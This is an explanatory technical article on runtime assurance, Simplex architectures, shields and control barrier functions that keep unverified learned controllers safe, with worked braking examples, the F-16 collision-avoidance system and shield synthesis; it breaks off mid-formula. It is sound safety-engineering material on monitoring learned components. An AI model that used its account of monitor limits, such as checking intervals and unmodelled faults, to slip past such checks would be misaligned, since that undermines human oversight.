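# Shields, runtime assurance and assume-guarantee contracts around unverified learned components

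## What does it mean to put a verified wrapper around an unverified component?

A verified wrapper is a simple mechanism that stands between a component nobody can verify and whatever that component acts on. To verify a program or a controller is to prove mathematically that it meets a stated requirement in every case the proof covers. Engineers can do this for short programs and well-understood control laws, but mostly not for a *learned component*, which is a controller, planner or perception module (usually a neural network) produced by training. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda for machines that combine software with physical parts, says complete verification of realistic learned systems is still out of reach and recommends enforcement at run time to fill the gap.

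The engineer leaves the learned component as it is and verifies the parts around it. The wrapper limits what the component's outputs can cause, so the proof can cover the whole system without making any claim about the component's internals.

### Checking an output: the sorting program

Lui Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* illustrates the idea with two sorting programs, neither of which involves learning. One is bubble sort, which passes through a list repeatedly, swapping neighbours that are out of order, until none are left. It is slow but simple enough to verify. The other is fast but complicated, and nobody has managed to verify it. Sha wants to combine the speed of the second with the correctness of the first.

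In Sha's design, the fast sorter can access the list only through a small verified object called "permute", which can move items but not change, add or delete them. A timer, set from the fast sorter's expected speed, runs while it sorts. When the sorter finishes, "permute" checks the order by comparing each item with the next, which takes time proportional to the length of the list. If the sorter finishes in time and the list passes the check, the system outputs the list. Otherwise, the system uses bubble sort.

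The result is correct whatever the fast sorter does. A correct output must contain exactly the input's items, in order. The permute object guarantees that the items stay the same, because it only allows them to be rearranged. The check guarantees the order of any list the system accepts from the fast sorter. If the sorter returns a jumbled list, crashes or loops forever, the check fails or the timer runs out, and bubble sort sorts the list, which still holds the original items. The argument does not depend on how the fast sorter works, so Sha can say that it holds for all possible sorting components, including a human being.

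Sha describes a patient after surgery who presses a button on an infusion pump to get more morphine. Nobody can verify the patient's behavior, but the pump still has to be safe whatever the patient presses.

Limiting the program to rearranging the items matters because a check of the order alone would pass a program that always returns an empty list. In *Certifying Algorithms*, a talk on programs whose answers a second program can check, Mehlhorn says the hard part is checking that the output contains the same items as the input. Sha's design doesn't need that check because the program has no way to add, remove or change items.

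The wrapper adds little computation when the fast sorter works well. Checking the order of a 1,000-item list takes 999 comparisons, while bubble sort may need 499,500. When the fast sorter works badly, the user waits for the timer to run out and then for bubble sort to finish. That total wait is the guaranteed worst case, and an engineer can shorten it by verifying a faster sorter to use as the fallback.

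Another way to get reliability would be to build three complicated versions and take a majority vote. Course slides based on Sha's, the University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, argue against this with a formula for the probability that a program runs for a time *t* without failing:

*R* = e^(−*kCt*/*E*)

Here *C* is the program's complexity, *E* the effort that goes into building it, and *k* a constant. A program that fails once in ten years on average has a 90.5 percent probability of getting through one year without failing. If the same total effort is split equally among three versions with a majority vote, the probability falls to 83.3 percent. If half the effort goes to the program and half to a backup one tenth as complex, which takes over whenever the program fails, the probability rises to 99.6 percent. These figures are only illustrative. They assume that failures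 are independent and that the handover always works, and the formula rests on general postulates (complexity breeds bugs, the last bugs are the hardest to find), not on failure records. The backup can be simple because it has less to do. In a car with power steering, the mechanical linkage only has to keep the car steerable when the power fails, while the powered part makes steering easier.

### Checking where an action leads: the car and the cliff

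Sorting is a favourable case because anyone can recognise a correct answer. Sha points out that it may be impossible to tell whether a single command from a machine's complex controller is correct, but it may still be possible to tell whether the simple controller can handle the resulting state. Sha's rule is to reject any command that might lead to instability and accept all others without proof that they are correct.

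Suppose a learned controller drives a car along a straight road that ends at a cliff. Once a second, it accelerates, holds its speed or brakes. The car's *state* is the information a model must include about it at one moment, here its speed and its distance from the edge. An *action* is one of the three choices. A *policy* is the rule, possibly random, that the controller uses to choose its next action. On a dry road, the state and action together determine the next state, but on a road with wet patches, a second of braking might reduce the speed by 5 metres per second with probability 0.9 and by only 2 with probability 0.1. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is a model in which each action in a state leads to next states with fixed probabilities.

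A *safety property* requires that something bad never happens, such as a car going over the edge of a cliff, and any violation shows up in finite time. A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens, such as the car reaching the car park. No finite run can refute it, because the car may still arrive later. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) count a requirement to arrive within 30 minutes as a safety property, because any failure is clear once the 30 minutes are up. Wrappers mostly enforce safety properties, some of which can be satisfied by doing nothing, as when a car avoids going over the edge by never leaving its garage.

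If the brakes slow the car by 5 metres per second every second, a car at speed *v* needs *v*²/10 metres to stop, which is 40 metres at 20 metres per second. Suppose the car is travelling at that speed, 65 metres from the edge. If it holds its speed for a second, it is 45 metres from the edge and can still stop. If it gains 2 metres per second over that second instead, it is 44 metres from the edge at 22 metres per second and needs 48.4 metres to stop. It is still on the road, but it will go over the edge even if it brakes immediately.

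A second later, at 45 metres, the same action is no longer safe. Holding the speed would leave 25 metres of road where the car needs 40, so the only acceptable action is to brake. Inspecting the command alone could not show that it was safe at 65 metres but not at 45.

An action that breaks no rule now can lead to states from which disaster is unavoidable, which Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, call the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. A wrapper that forbids only the disaster itself therefore intervenes too late to prevent it. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) makes the general point that a rule of staying out of the failure states at each step may eventually become impossible to obey. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car heading at a wall, and distinguish the states in which the car has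 not hit the wall from the smaller set in which it can still avoid doing so.

States in that smaller set are *recoverable*. From a recoverable state, the system can stay safe from then on, whatever its surroundings do within the limits of the model. A *safe action* is one that, according to the model, keeps the system in a recoverable state. For the car, a state is recoverable when *v*²/10 is no more than the distance to the edge.

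These two definitions are enough to prove that a car starting in a recoverable state never goes over the edge, provided the wrapper lets through only safe actions. In a recoverable state, at least one action is safe, namely the first step of the behaviour that would save the car. A safe action leads to another recoverable state, where the same reasoning applies a second later. No state beyond the edge is recoverable, so the car never reaches one. As with the sorter, the proof doesn't depend on how the controller chooses.

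When the wrapper refuses an action, a *fallback* takes over. This is a simple verified controller or action, such as full braking for the car. The fallback also gives the wrapper a practical test for recoverability, since a computer can predict what the fallback would do from the next state. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) states the rule that the wrapper accepts an action if the fallback could keep the system out of failure from the state that follows, and applies the fallback otherwise.

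A test tied to one fallback is stricter than the general definition. A car that could still escape down a side road fails this test if its fallback can only brake in a straight line. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026), a review of such designs, also requires the fallback to bring the system, within a fixed time, into a set of states that it never has to leave. A car can meet this condition by stopping. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest a circling pattern clear of obstacles.

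Crenshaw (2008), in the dissertation *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, supervised by Sha, states the condition that choosing the complex controller's command now must not prevent the simple controller from ensuring safety later. Sha finds the same principle in the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller was new and elaborate, while its secondary controller used control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for decades. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the conditions in which the secondary controller can keep it stable.

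The control wrapper guarantees less than the sorting wrapper, which ensures that every list Sha's system outputs is fully correct. The recoverability test checks only whether recovery is still possible, so a car that passes it may still drive too slowly, take the wrong road or go in circles.

### What has to be true of the simple parts

Both proofs assume that the check and the fallback work when the system needs them. Sha turns this assumption into three requirements, each of which engineers must verify under a stated *fault model*, the list of failures the design is meant to withstand.

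- Protection: faults in the complex component cannot corrupt the simple component or the software that joins the two. In the sorting example the two programs run in separate virtual machines. If a learned driving program could overwrite the memory that holds the braking routine, a proof about that routine would be worth nothing.
- Timeliness: the simple component runs within its deadlines. At 20 metres per second, a brake command that arrives two seconds late arrives 40 metres too late.
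- Fault tolerance: the simple component functions correctly in spite of every fault in the fault model.

The third duty depends on how complete its list is. Crenshaw describes an early prototype that balanced a rod on a moving cart. Developers could load untested controllers into it while it ran, and a simple controller took over whenever the rod strayed too far. A corrupt sensor would still have made the rod fall, because both the check and the simple controller relied on its reading. Crenshaw concludes that such a system protects only the properties it can monitor, and only against faults its developers anticipated.

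### The model and the world

The proof about the car assumes that the brakes reduce its speed by 5 metres per second every second. On ice, they may reduce it by only 2. The car at 65 metres then needs 100 metres to stop, so it can no longer stop in time, but the wrapper still calculates with 5 and accepts another second at full speed. The proof contains no error, but it applies only to a car that brakes as well as the model assumes. Hobbs and colleagues warn that real systems generally deviate from their models, and that a significant deviation invalidates the guarantee. Könighofer and colleagues likewise describe a shield's guarantees as always relative to its model of the world.

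Even the guarantee of a verified sorting program depends on a condition of this kind. Meseguer (2014), in *Taming distributed system complexity through formal patterns*, considers a sorter whose proof requires that, of any two items, one comes before the other or they are equal. If a user orders numbers by divisibility, 2 comes before 6 because 2 divides 6, but neither 2 nor 3 divides the other, so the list 6, 3, 2 may come out as 2, 3, 6 or as 3, 2, 6. The guarantee no longer applies, even though the program is unchanged.

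Such conditions are *assumptions* that connect the model to the world. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, call them a "bridge" between what someone has proved and what should hold of the deployed system. For the car, they include the strength of the brakes, the accuracy of the distance sensor and the firmness of the ground near the edge. Engineers can test assumptions that are written down, but the list may still be incomplete. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), on AI agents that write software, argues that formal models can expose assumptions and narrow the gap to reality, but that nobody can certify the gap as closed in an open and changing setting. Certification is possible where people have explicitly bounded both the relevant part of the real world and what they want from the system. This is nearly the case for a list of numbers in a computer,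 but not for a public road.

Engineers build such protection in three main ways. *Runtime assurance* puts a monitor and a verified fallback beside the learned controller. In its best-known form, the Simplex architecture, the fallback takes control when the system approaches an unsafe region (*Synergistic Simplex*, 2026). A *shield* is a wrapper that an algorithm computes from a formal specification and a model of the environment, and it allows the agent only those actions it classifies as safe. An *assume-guarantee contract* states what a component must deliver and under which conditions. For example, it might require a learned camera module to report the distance to the edge to within two metres in daylight. Engineers can then prove the rest of the system safe by assuming the contract holds, and examine the module separately.

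## How does runtime assurance take control from an unverified controller in time?

A fallback controller must take over while it can still keep the system safe. Engineers therefore have to work out the latest safe moment to switch, assuming the learned controller does the worst it could before the next check. They also don't want to switch much earlier, because the fallback usually performs worse than the learned controller.

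### Simplex and the problem of upgrading a running factory

Simplex began in the 1990s as a way to upgrade control software without stopping the machinery it controls. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a research department that raised a product's yield and quality on a pilot plant. The main plant never adopted the improvement because the technician who wrote its control programs had left, and the last attempt to modify them had brought the whole process down.

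Many critical systems run the same program on several computers and take a majority vote, which makes the program harder to upgrade. Upgrading a minority of the computers has no effect because the others outvote them, while upgrading the majority makes the system fail if the new program has a bug. Sha and colleagues call this the upgrade paradox. They avoid it by judging a controller by its effect on the plant (the machine or process under control) instead of comparing its commands with those of other controllers. Two controllers may then behave differently as long as both meet the requirements, just as an oxygen mask and a pressurised cabin both keep airline passengers alive.

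To install a new controller, the system feeds it live data without using its output. Once the output settles, the system switches from the old controller to the new one. A trusted "safety unit" handles all the new controller's communication with the outside and can cut the controller off. The developers demonstrated this on a balancing rod, like the early prototype described above, and let audience members add any bugs they liked to the control software. Their changes could improve the balancing but not degrade it. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The Simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, applied the design to a vapour deposition process used to make semiconductors.

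The upgrade problem and the learning problem have the same structure, because in both cases a promising controller has to run before anyone can vouch for it. Hobbs and colleagues describe the modern version as four parts connected to the plant:

- The *high-performance controller* normally runs the plant. It can be a neural network, complex software or a human pilot, and nobody has fully verified it.
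- The fallback continuously computes a safe command, so that one is always ready.
- The *monitor* watches the plant's state, and often the proposed command too, for signs that the system is about to cross a safety boundary.
- The *decision logic* sends one of the two commands to the plant. It contains the switching rule and the rule for handing control back.

The pattern also works for perception. Crenshaw used it in a fleet of model cars, which stop when the vision system's estimate of their position is uncertain.

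### The latest safe moment to brake

Suppose the car from the cliff example has better brakes. It is travelling at *v* = 20 metres per second, and the fallback is full braking, which slows it by *b* = 8 metres per second every second. The learned controller can accelerate the car by at most *a* = 3 metres per second every second. The monitor checks every *T* = 0.1 seconds.

From 20 metres per second, the car needs *v*²/(2*b*) = 25 metres to stop. A monitor that waited until only 25 metres remained would be too late, because the learned controller keeps control until the next check. In the worst case, it accelerates as hard as it can for the whole 0.1 seconds. During that time, the car covers 20 × 0.1 + ½ × 3 × 0.1² = 2.015 metres and reaches 20.3 metres per second. It then needs 20.3²/16 = 25.76 metres to stop. The learned controller may therefore keep control only if the car is at least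 2.015 + 25.76 metres from the edge, or about 27.8 metres. In general, the distance *d* to the edge must satisfy

*d* ≥ *vT* + *aT*²/2 + (*v* + *aT*)²/(2*b*)

If the monitor left out the extra 2.8 metres and used the 25-metre figure, it would let the learned controller continue at 25.1 metres from the edge. After a tenth of a second of full acceleration, the car would be 23.1 metres from the edge and need 25.8 metres to stop. Even with the brakes fully on, it would go over the edge at about 6.5 metres per second.

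With the correct threshold, a car that passes one check will still be able to stop when the next one happens, so the earlier proof that it never goes over the edge also applies.

A slower monitor needs a larger threshold. With one check per second, the learned controller would have to give up control at 54.6 metres, compared with 25.3 metres at a hundred checks per second. A faster monitor therefore increases the wrapper's *permissiveness*, which is how much of the learned controller's behaviour it leaves unchanged. Brake delay also raises the threshold. If the brakes take another 0.2 seconds to respond while the car keeps accelerating, the threshold for the original monitor rises from 27.8 to 33.4 metres.

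All these distances assume that the brakes work as modelled, which may not be true on a wet road or after a mechanical fault. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that Simplex copes well with software failures but may not work after a physical failure, because the fallback controller was designed for how the machine behaved before the failure.

### Handing control back

The simplest rule, used in what engineers call an *unlatched* system, returns control to the learned controller as soon as the check passes again. Suppose the check fails with the car 27.7 metres from the edge. After 0.1 seconds of full braking, the car is travelling at 19.2 metres per second and is 25.74 metres from the edge. The threshold at that speed is 25.70 metres, so the learned controller gets control back. If it accelerates fully again, the next check finds the car 23.8 metres from the edge, but it needs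 26.5 metres, so the brakes come back on. The car is safe throughout, but it has gone from full braking to full acceleration and back within 0.2 seconds. Hobbs and colleagues call this alternation *chatter* and warn that it can wear out actuators, interrupt other components and make the ride unpleasant.

A *latched* system leaves the fallback in control until a separate release condition holds. The condition might be that a fixed time has passed, the machine has reached a particular state, or a human operator has investigated and reset the system. Another common remedy uses two thresholds. The fallback takes over at the outer one and gives control back only when the system is well inside the inner one. Both remedies reduce permissiveness because the fallback stays in control after the immediate danger has passed.

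### Adjusting an action instead of replacing it

A wrapper can also act as a filter, avoiding abrupt changes by making the smallest correction that keeps the system safe. If the learned controller commands hard acceleration, the filter might substitute gentle acceleration or light braking. Most such filters use a *control barrier function*.

A control barrier function gives each state a number *h*, which is zero or positive inside a chosen safe set and negative outside it. The function must also satisfy a condition on how fast *h* can fall. From every state in the set, at least one available action must achieve

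d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*γh*

where *γ* is a positive constant that the engineer chooses. (The general definition allows any increasing function of *h* that is zero when *h* is zero.) The condition lets *h* fall quickly when it is large, but only slowly when it is small. At *h* = 0 it must not fall at all, so a system that starts inside the set stays there. At each moment, the filter chooses the action closest to the learned controller's proposal from all those that meet the condition. For many machines this is a *quadratic program*, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly.

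For the car, a suitable function is *h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*b*), the distance that would be left over if the car braked fully from now on. If the controller asks for acceleration *u*, the distance *d* shrinks at rate *v* and the speed changes at rate *u*, so

d*h*/d*t* = −*v* − *vu*/*b*

Substituting this into the condition and solving for *u* gives a limit on the acceleration of a moving car:

*u* ≤ *b*(*γh*/*v* − 1)

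Suppose *γ* is 1 per second and the car is travelling at 20 metres per second. At 45 metres from the edge, *h* is 45 − 25 = 20 and the limit is 8 × (20/20 − 1) = 0, so the car may hold its speed but not accelerate. At 35 metres and the same speed, *h* is 10 and the limit is 8 × (10/20 − 1) = −4, so the car must brake with at least half strength. At 25 metres, *h* is zero and the filter requires full braking. An allowed action always exists, because full braking keeps *h* constant.

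The smoother ride leaves the controller less freedom. With *γ* = 1, the filter starts to restrict full acceleration at 52.5 metres, almost 25 metres earlier than the switching monitor intervenes. Raising *γ* to 10 moves that point to 27.75 metres, but the limit then drops from full acceleration to full braking over less than three metres. A much higher *γ* would be unsafe with a check every 0.1 seconds, because the proof assumes that the filter corrects the action continuously, and the car could use up all its remaining margin between two checks.

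The speed term in *h* also lets the filter determine which accelerations to forbid. If *h* were the distance *d* alone, its rate of change would be −*v*, which doesn't include the acceleration *u*, so the filter could only detect that the car was getting closer to the edge. Hobbs and colleagues give the same example for a car approaching a wall. Engineers can sometimes repair such a function by including its rate of change, as the speed term does here.

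### Machines with no simple formula

An engineer can write a one-line formula for the recoverable states of a car on a straight road, but there may be no known suitable formula for a walking robot or a pair of drones. In *The Safety Filter*, a review that places these methods in one framework, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) say that finding a valid control barrier function is often hard and that existing methods cover only some kinds of system.

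*Reachability analysis* computes the recoverable states directly. It treats safety as a game between the controller, which tries to avoid failure, and an opponent that chooses the disturbances, such as gusts of wind. Let *g*(*x*) measure how far state *x* is from failure. The computer works backwards from the end of the game, using

*V*ₖ(*x*) = min{ *g*(*x*), maxᵤ min_d *V*ₖ₊₁(*f*(*x*, *u*, *d*)) }

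Here *f* gives the next state after action *u* and disturbance *d* (not the distance *d* in the car example). *V* is the smallest margin the system will ever have under the best possible control and the worst possible disturbances. A state is recoverable exactly when its final value of *V* is zero or more. A switching filter built on *V* lets an action through if *V* will be at least zero in the next state, whatever the disturbance.

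For the braking car without disturbances, the smallest future margin is the distance left over after full braking, so *V* is the same function as *h* above. More generally, Hsu and colleagues note that *V* can serve as a control barrier function whenever it is smooth enough, and that it covers every recoverable state. But *V* is hard to compute for systems with many variables. Computers usually store it on a grid, and with 100 points per variable, six variables need a trillion entries. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit for general nonlinear systems at about six continuous variables. Neural networks can approximate *V* for larger systems, but the guarantee does not hold for a filter that relies on such an approximation.

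*Predictive filters* avoid computing the whole set by applying the fallback test from the previous section only to the state the system is about to enter. In *model predictive shielding*, the computer runs this test by simulating the proposed action and then the fallback. If the action fails the test, the fallback can still take over safely, because the previous check showed that it could keep the system safe starting from the current state.

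This method can use an unverified fallback. Hobbs and colleagues explain that a neural network could propose the recovery plans if a monitor checks each plan before it is relied on. If the network finds no new safe plan, the machine follows the last one that passed. The proof then depends on the simulation and the final set, not on the quality of the planner.

A computer usually checks the simulated path at a finite number of points, so it can miss a collision between two of them unless the engineer adds a margin. Small errors in the model can also grow along the path, which makes long predictions less reliable.

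One remedy is to predict every state the system could reach under a bounded disturbance. Llanes, Abate and Coogan did this for two quadrotor drones, a system with eight variables, in *Safety from Fast, In-the-Loop Reachability with Application to UAVs*. Their method runs a single simulation with twice as many variables to find a box that contains all the reachable states. A filter then adjusts the controls so that the box stays within reach of a known safe region. On a small onboard computer, computing the box took less than five milliseconds and adjusting the controls took less than one, so the filter could update 100 times a second. In the flight test, an unsafe controller directed both drones to the same point, and the filter kept them apart.

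*Tube model predictive control* computes a new recovery plan at every step, with a first action as close as possible to the learned controller's proposal. The plan must end in a safe set. It must also keep a "tube" around it, wide enough for the worst disturbances, clear of failure. Hsu and colleagues warn that this can take a lot of computation for complicated machines.

### What the different filters cost to run

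Hobbs and colleagues classify filters by how they check safety and how they intervene. An *explicit* filter uses a safe set that engineers worked out beforehand, while an *implicit* filter simulates the fallback as the system runs. Either kind can intervene by switching to the fallback or by optimising, which means finding the smallest safe correction. The braking threshold is an explicit switching filter, and the control barrier function for the car is an explicit optimising one.

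In *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*, Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021) tested all four combinations on the same simulated task. One spacecraft approaches another from nearly ten kilometres away and must obey a speed limit that tightens as it gets closer. The main controller steers toward the target and ignores the limit. The table shows each filter's average computing time over 100 simulations, relative to the fastest.

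| Monitoring | Intervention | Relative computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Switching | 1.00 |
| Explicit | Optimising | 3.25 |
| Implicit | Switching | 11.31 |
| Implicit | Optimising | 13.33 |

All four filters kept the spacecraft within its limits. Simulating the fallback took far more computation than optimising the correction, and the implicit switching filter also switched rapidly back and forth between controllers. Dunlap and colleagues therefore recommend an explicit filter whenever engineers can define the safe set, and an optimisation-based filter for physical tests and operations if the computer is fast enough.

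However, the task favoured the explicit filters. The thrusters were strong enough that every state within the speed limits was recoverable, so the engineers could use those limits as the safe set. On many machines, the safe set is the hardest thing to find. The implicit filters looked only five seconds ahead, and a longer prediction would have taken longer to compute.

### The F-16 ground-collision system

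The best-documented runtime assurance system in service, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), protects human pilots rather than learned controllers. It has flown on F-16 fighter aircraft since 2014. Its fallback is one fixed manoeuvre, in which the aircraft rolls until its wings are level and then pulls up at 5g (five times the force of gravity).

According to Hobbs and colleagues, Auto GCAS continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began that manoeuvre. It compares this path with a digital map of the terrain, plus a safety buffer. If the path meets the terrain or the buffer, the system takes control and pulls up. It returns control once the aircraft will clear the ground. In the terms above, Auto GCAS is an implicit switching filter with a latch.

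Pilots would not accept a recovery system that intervened whenever they flew low on purpose. The developers timed recoveries by "time available", where zero means that the aircraft would just scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they became uncomfortable. The developers concluded from the results that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds available. One pilot said that a single false alarm would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

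The same concern shaped the order of the requirements: do no harm, do not interfere, and only then prevent collisions. The system does not take over during landing or aerial refuelling, at very low speed, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. Pilots can also turn it off or choose a smaller safety buffer for low flying. These exceptions made the system acceptable, but they leave gaps in protection that people might not expect from a system called "automatic".

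In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9g. The aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, in another aircraft, radioed three times for the student to recover. At about the time of the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

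An Air Force Research Laboratory article by Castrejon, *AFRL researcher impacts community with runtime assurance*, later credited the system with saving 13 lives and 12 aircraft. These figures are strong evidence that a simple fallback can rescue an aircraft whose main controller has failed completely. They don't give a failure rate, because the article doesn't count the dangerous dives in which the system did nothing or acted too late.

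Test pilots use a related arrangement for experimental autonomy software. Castrejon describes two aircraft at the Air Force's test pilot school, the X-62A and a modified Learjet, whose monitors confine the software to a reduced range of speeds and other flight conditions. If the software leaves that range, a human pilot takes over. The pilot is a capable but unverified fallback, so this design supports careful testing but not a mathematical proof.

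### Neural networks under a Simplex monitor

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built Simplex systems around two neural controllers. In both, a program called a hypervisor divides one computer into two isolated parts. The neural network runs in one part, and the monitor, the fallback and the connections to the motors are in the other, so a crash or cyberattack on the neural network's side should not reach them.

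The first system balances a pendulum on a rotating arm. The fallback is a conventional controller, and the engineers estimated the states from which it can rebalance the pendulum. They measured danger with a number that is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the boundary of the estimated region. The fallback takes over when the number reaches 1 and keeps control until it falls below 0.1, which prevents rapid switching between the two controllers. When the experimenters pushed the pendulum hard, the neural controller began to lose control of it, and the fallback rebalanced it before returning control to the network.

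The controller has to produce a command every 4 milliseconds, and the slowest of 10,000 measured cycles took 3.976 milliseconds. The monitor also checks that the network's commands are fresh, so it can respond to a late command as well as a bad one.

The pendulum monitor checks the present state but not the state after the next action, which the braking calculation needed to check. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that one bad command could in principle carry the pendulum past the point of recovery before the next check, and that a guarantee requires a one-step prediction. They left the prediction out because computing time was short and their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious, and they never saw such a failure in their experiments. They also simulated the edge of the region with the model's parameters varied by 5 percent and found no unrecoverable states inside the region.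 These results are good evidence for the monitor, but without the prediction it doesn't have the full Simplex guarantee.

The second system is a small wheeled robot that drives along a corridor. Its neural controller uses a laser scanner and a camera, while its monitor uses only the laser scanner. As the robot approaches an obstacle, it enters zones with speed limits of 1.5 and then 1 metre per second. In the innermost zone it stops, and a human has to approve a restart. When the experimenters threw a cardboard box in front of it, the robot triggered a stop within its 100-millisecond cycle. In a simulated attack that doubled the neural controller's speed commands, the fallback slowed the robot whenever it came too close to a wall, and the robot still finished the course.

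The engineers set the robot's zones by experiment because its wheels slid on the smooth floor. They kept the side zones small, since larger ones would have caused too many false stops in a corridor about two metres wide. The side zones left enough room to avoid a collision at 1 metre per second, the network's normal top speed, but only the front zones were tested at the robot's full speed of 3 metres per second. The two parts of the computer are isolated in the same way as for the pendulum, but the argument that the fallback will act in time relies on tests instead of a model of the robot's motion.

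When the monitor in Neural Simplex, a 2020 design, rejects a neural controller's action and hands control to the fallback, the system uses that experience to train the network further, so that the fallback is needed less often. It later returns control to the network. Retraining doesn't affect the safety argument, which doesn't depend on the network.

### Aviation standards

Hobbs and colleagues explain that a commercial aircraft must satisfy strict safety requirements for every failure more likely than about once per billion flight hours. Conventional methods cannot show that a complex learned controller meets these requirements. Runtime assurance may offer a route to certification because engineers can concentrate on verifying the monitor, the fallback and the decision logic.

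The standards body ASTM applied this idea to unmanned aircraft in its standard F3269. The first version followed the Simplex architecture, and by 2022 a second version allowed other kinds of filter. The standard also covers aircraft with several fallbacks, such as one for avoiding the ground, one for avoiding other aircraft and one for staying out of forbidden airspace.

Several fallbacks can demand different manoeuvres at once. One experimental design deals with the most urgent danger first, as a human pilot would. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and enter forbidden airspace, it pulls up first and may cross the airspace boundary as a result. A combined system could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more to develop and takes longer. For certification, engineers therefore have to prove that each fallback works on its own and verify the logic that chooses between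 them. Even then, Hobbs and colleagues expect runtime assurance to add to the evidence for the main controller's safety, not to replace it.

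## How is a shield computed from a specification and a model?

When a model has a finite number of states and time advances in steps, a computer can compute the recoverable states exactly. A shield uses these states to list the safe actions in each state.

### From traffic lights to learning agents

Shields began as protection for electronic hardware. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) proposed attaching them to designs too complex to verify, such as a controller for the traffic lights where a farm road crosses a highway. The controller may respond to car sensors, pedestrian buttons, neighbouring lights, the time of day and the weather, so a full proof may be infeasible. But the safety requirements are short: the two roads never have green at once, both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both have red before green switches from one road to the other.

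Earlier enforcement methods halted a program that broke a rule, or held back its actions until they had proved harmless. Neither method works for traffic lights, which must show a signal at every moment. The shield reads each output of the controller and either passes it on or replaces it immediately. Bloem and colleagues set two requirements for it. *Correctness* means that the controller and shield together always satisfy the specification. *Minimum interference* means that the shield changes an output only when necessary and as little as possible, which rules out a shield that keeps both roads on red.

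In a test of the design, a planted bug occasionally switched the green light straight from the farm road to the highway. The shield showed red to both roads for one step and then passed the controller's outputs through again. The shield needed 5 memory cells and 41 logic gates.

After the shield corrects an output, there may be several outputs that a correct controller could have given, and the shield tracks all of them in parallel. In the worst case, the time needed to compute such a shield grows exponentially with the size of the specification. For a circuit that shares a connection between several devices, computing the shield took 0.1 seconds for one set of requirements with 12 states and four minutes for another with 18. For three other sets, the computation had not finished after an hour.

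*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea to *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The traffic-light shield needs no model of the road because its requirements concern only the lights. A shield for a learning agent does need a model of the environment, because the agent's actions matter for where they lead, as with the car and the cliff. The correction step is simpler, though, because the shield continues from the state that the corrected action leads to, without tracking alternatives.

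Könighofer and colleagues point to a similar, earlier arrangement in supervisory control theory, which Ramadge and Wonham set out in 1987. In that theory, a high-level controller can disable certain actions of the controllers below it.

### The water tank: writing the specification and the model

Alshiekh and colleagues explain the construction with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The agent opens and closes a valve on the inflow pipe and tries to save energy. The heater's consumption depends on the water level, but nobody knows exactly how, so the agent has to learn. When the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in each second. Outflow is 0 to 1 litre per second, depending on how much hot water people use. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear.

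The engineer writes these requirements in *linear temporal logic*, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". With one step per second, the specification is

G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100)
∧ G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))
∧ G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))

The second line applies when the valve is open now and closed a second later, and requires it to stay closed for the two seconds after that. The third line likewise requires a valve that has just opened to stay open for two more seconds.

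A program translates the formula into a *safety automaton*, a finite machine that reads what happens at each step and enters an error state as soon as a violation occurs. Any violation of a safety property shows up in finite time, so the machine can always detect it. The tank's automaton needs six states besides the error state, because the valve is either open or closed and has held its setting for one second, two seconds, or three or more. This method works for a liveness property only if the property is given a deadline. When Bloem and colleagues required an event within 256 steps instead of "eventually", the automaton grew to 259 states and the shield took 33 seconds to compute.

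The engineer also writes an *abstraction*, a finite model that must include everything the environment can do and may include behaviour that never occurs. It lists what is possible, without probabilities. For the tank, the abstraction rounds the level down to a whole number of litres, from 0 to 99, and leaves out the heater. If the valve is closed, the level stays the same or falls by up to 1 litre in a second. If the valve is open, the level may rise by up to 2 litres in a second but cannot fall, because at least 1 litre flows in and at most 1 flows out.

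### The safety game

The program combines the automaton and the abstraction into a *safety game* between the agent and the environment. Each state pairs a valve situation with a water level, such as "closed for one second, 40 litres". Six valve situations and 100 levels give 600 states, and an error state and a "paradise" state bring the total to 602. The paradise state covers any observation that the abstraction rules out, such as a jump of ten litres in a second. The agent wins automatically there because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the abstraction. It offers no protection elsewhere.

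At each turn the agent picks a valve setting, and the environment then changes the water level by any amount the abstraction allows. As in reachability analysis, the calculation treats the environment as an opponent, so the result holds however people use the water. But the calculation also gives unlikely events the same weight as common ones.

A state is *dangerous* if the environment can force a failure from it whatever the agent does. All other states are recoverable. The program finds the dangerous states by working backwards from the unsafe ones:

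*D*₀ = the unsafe states

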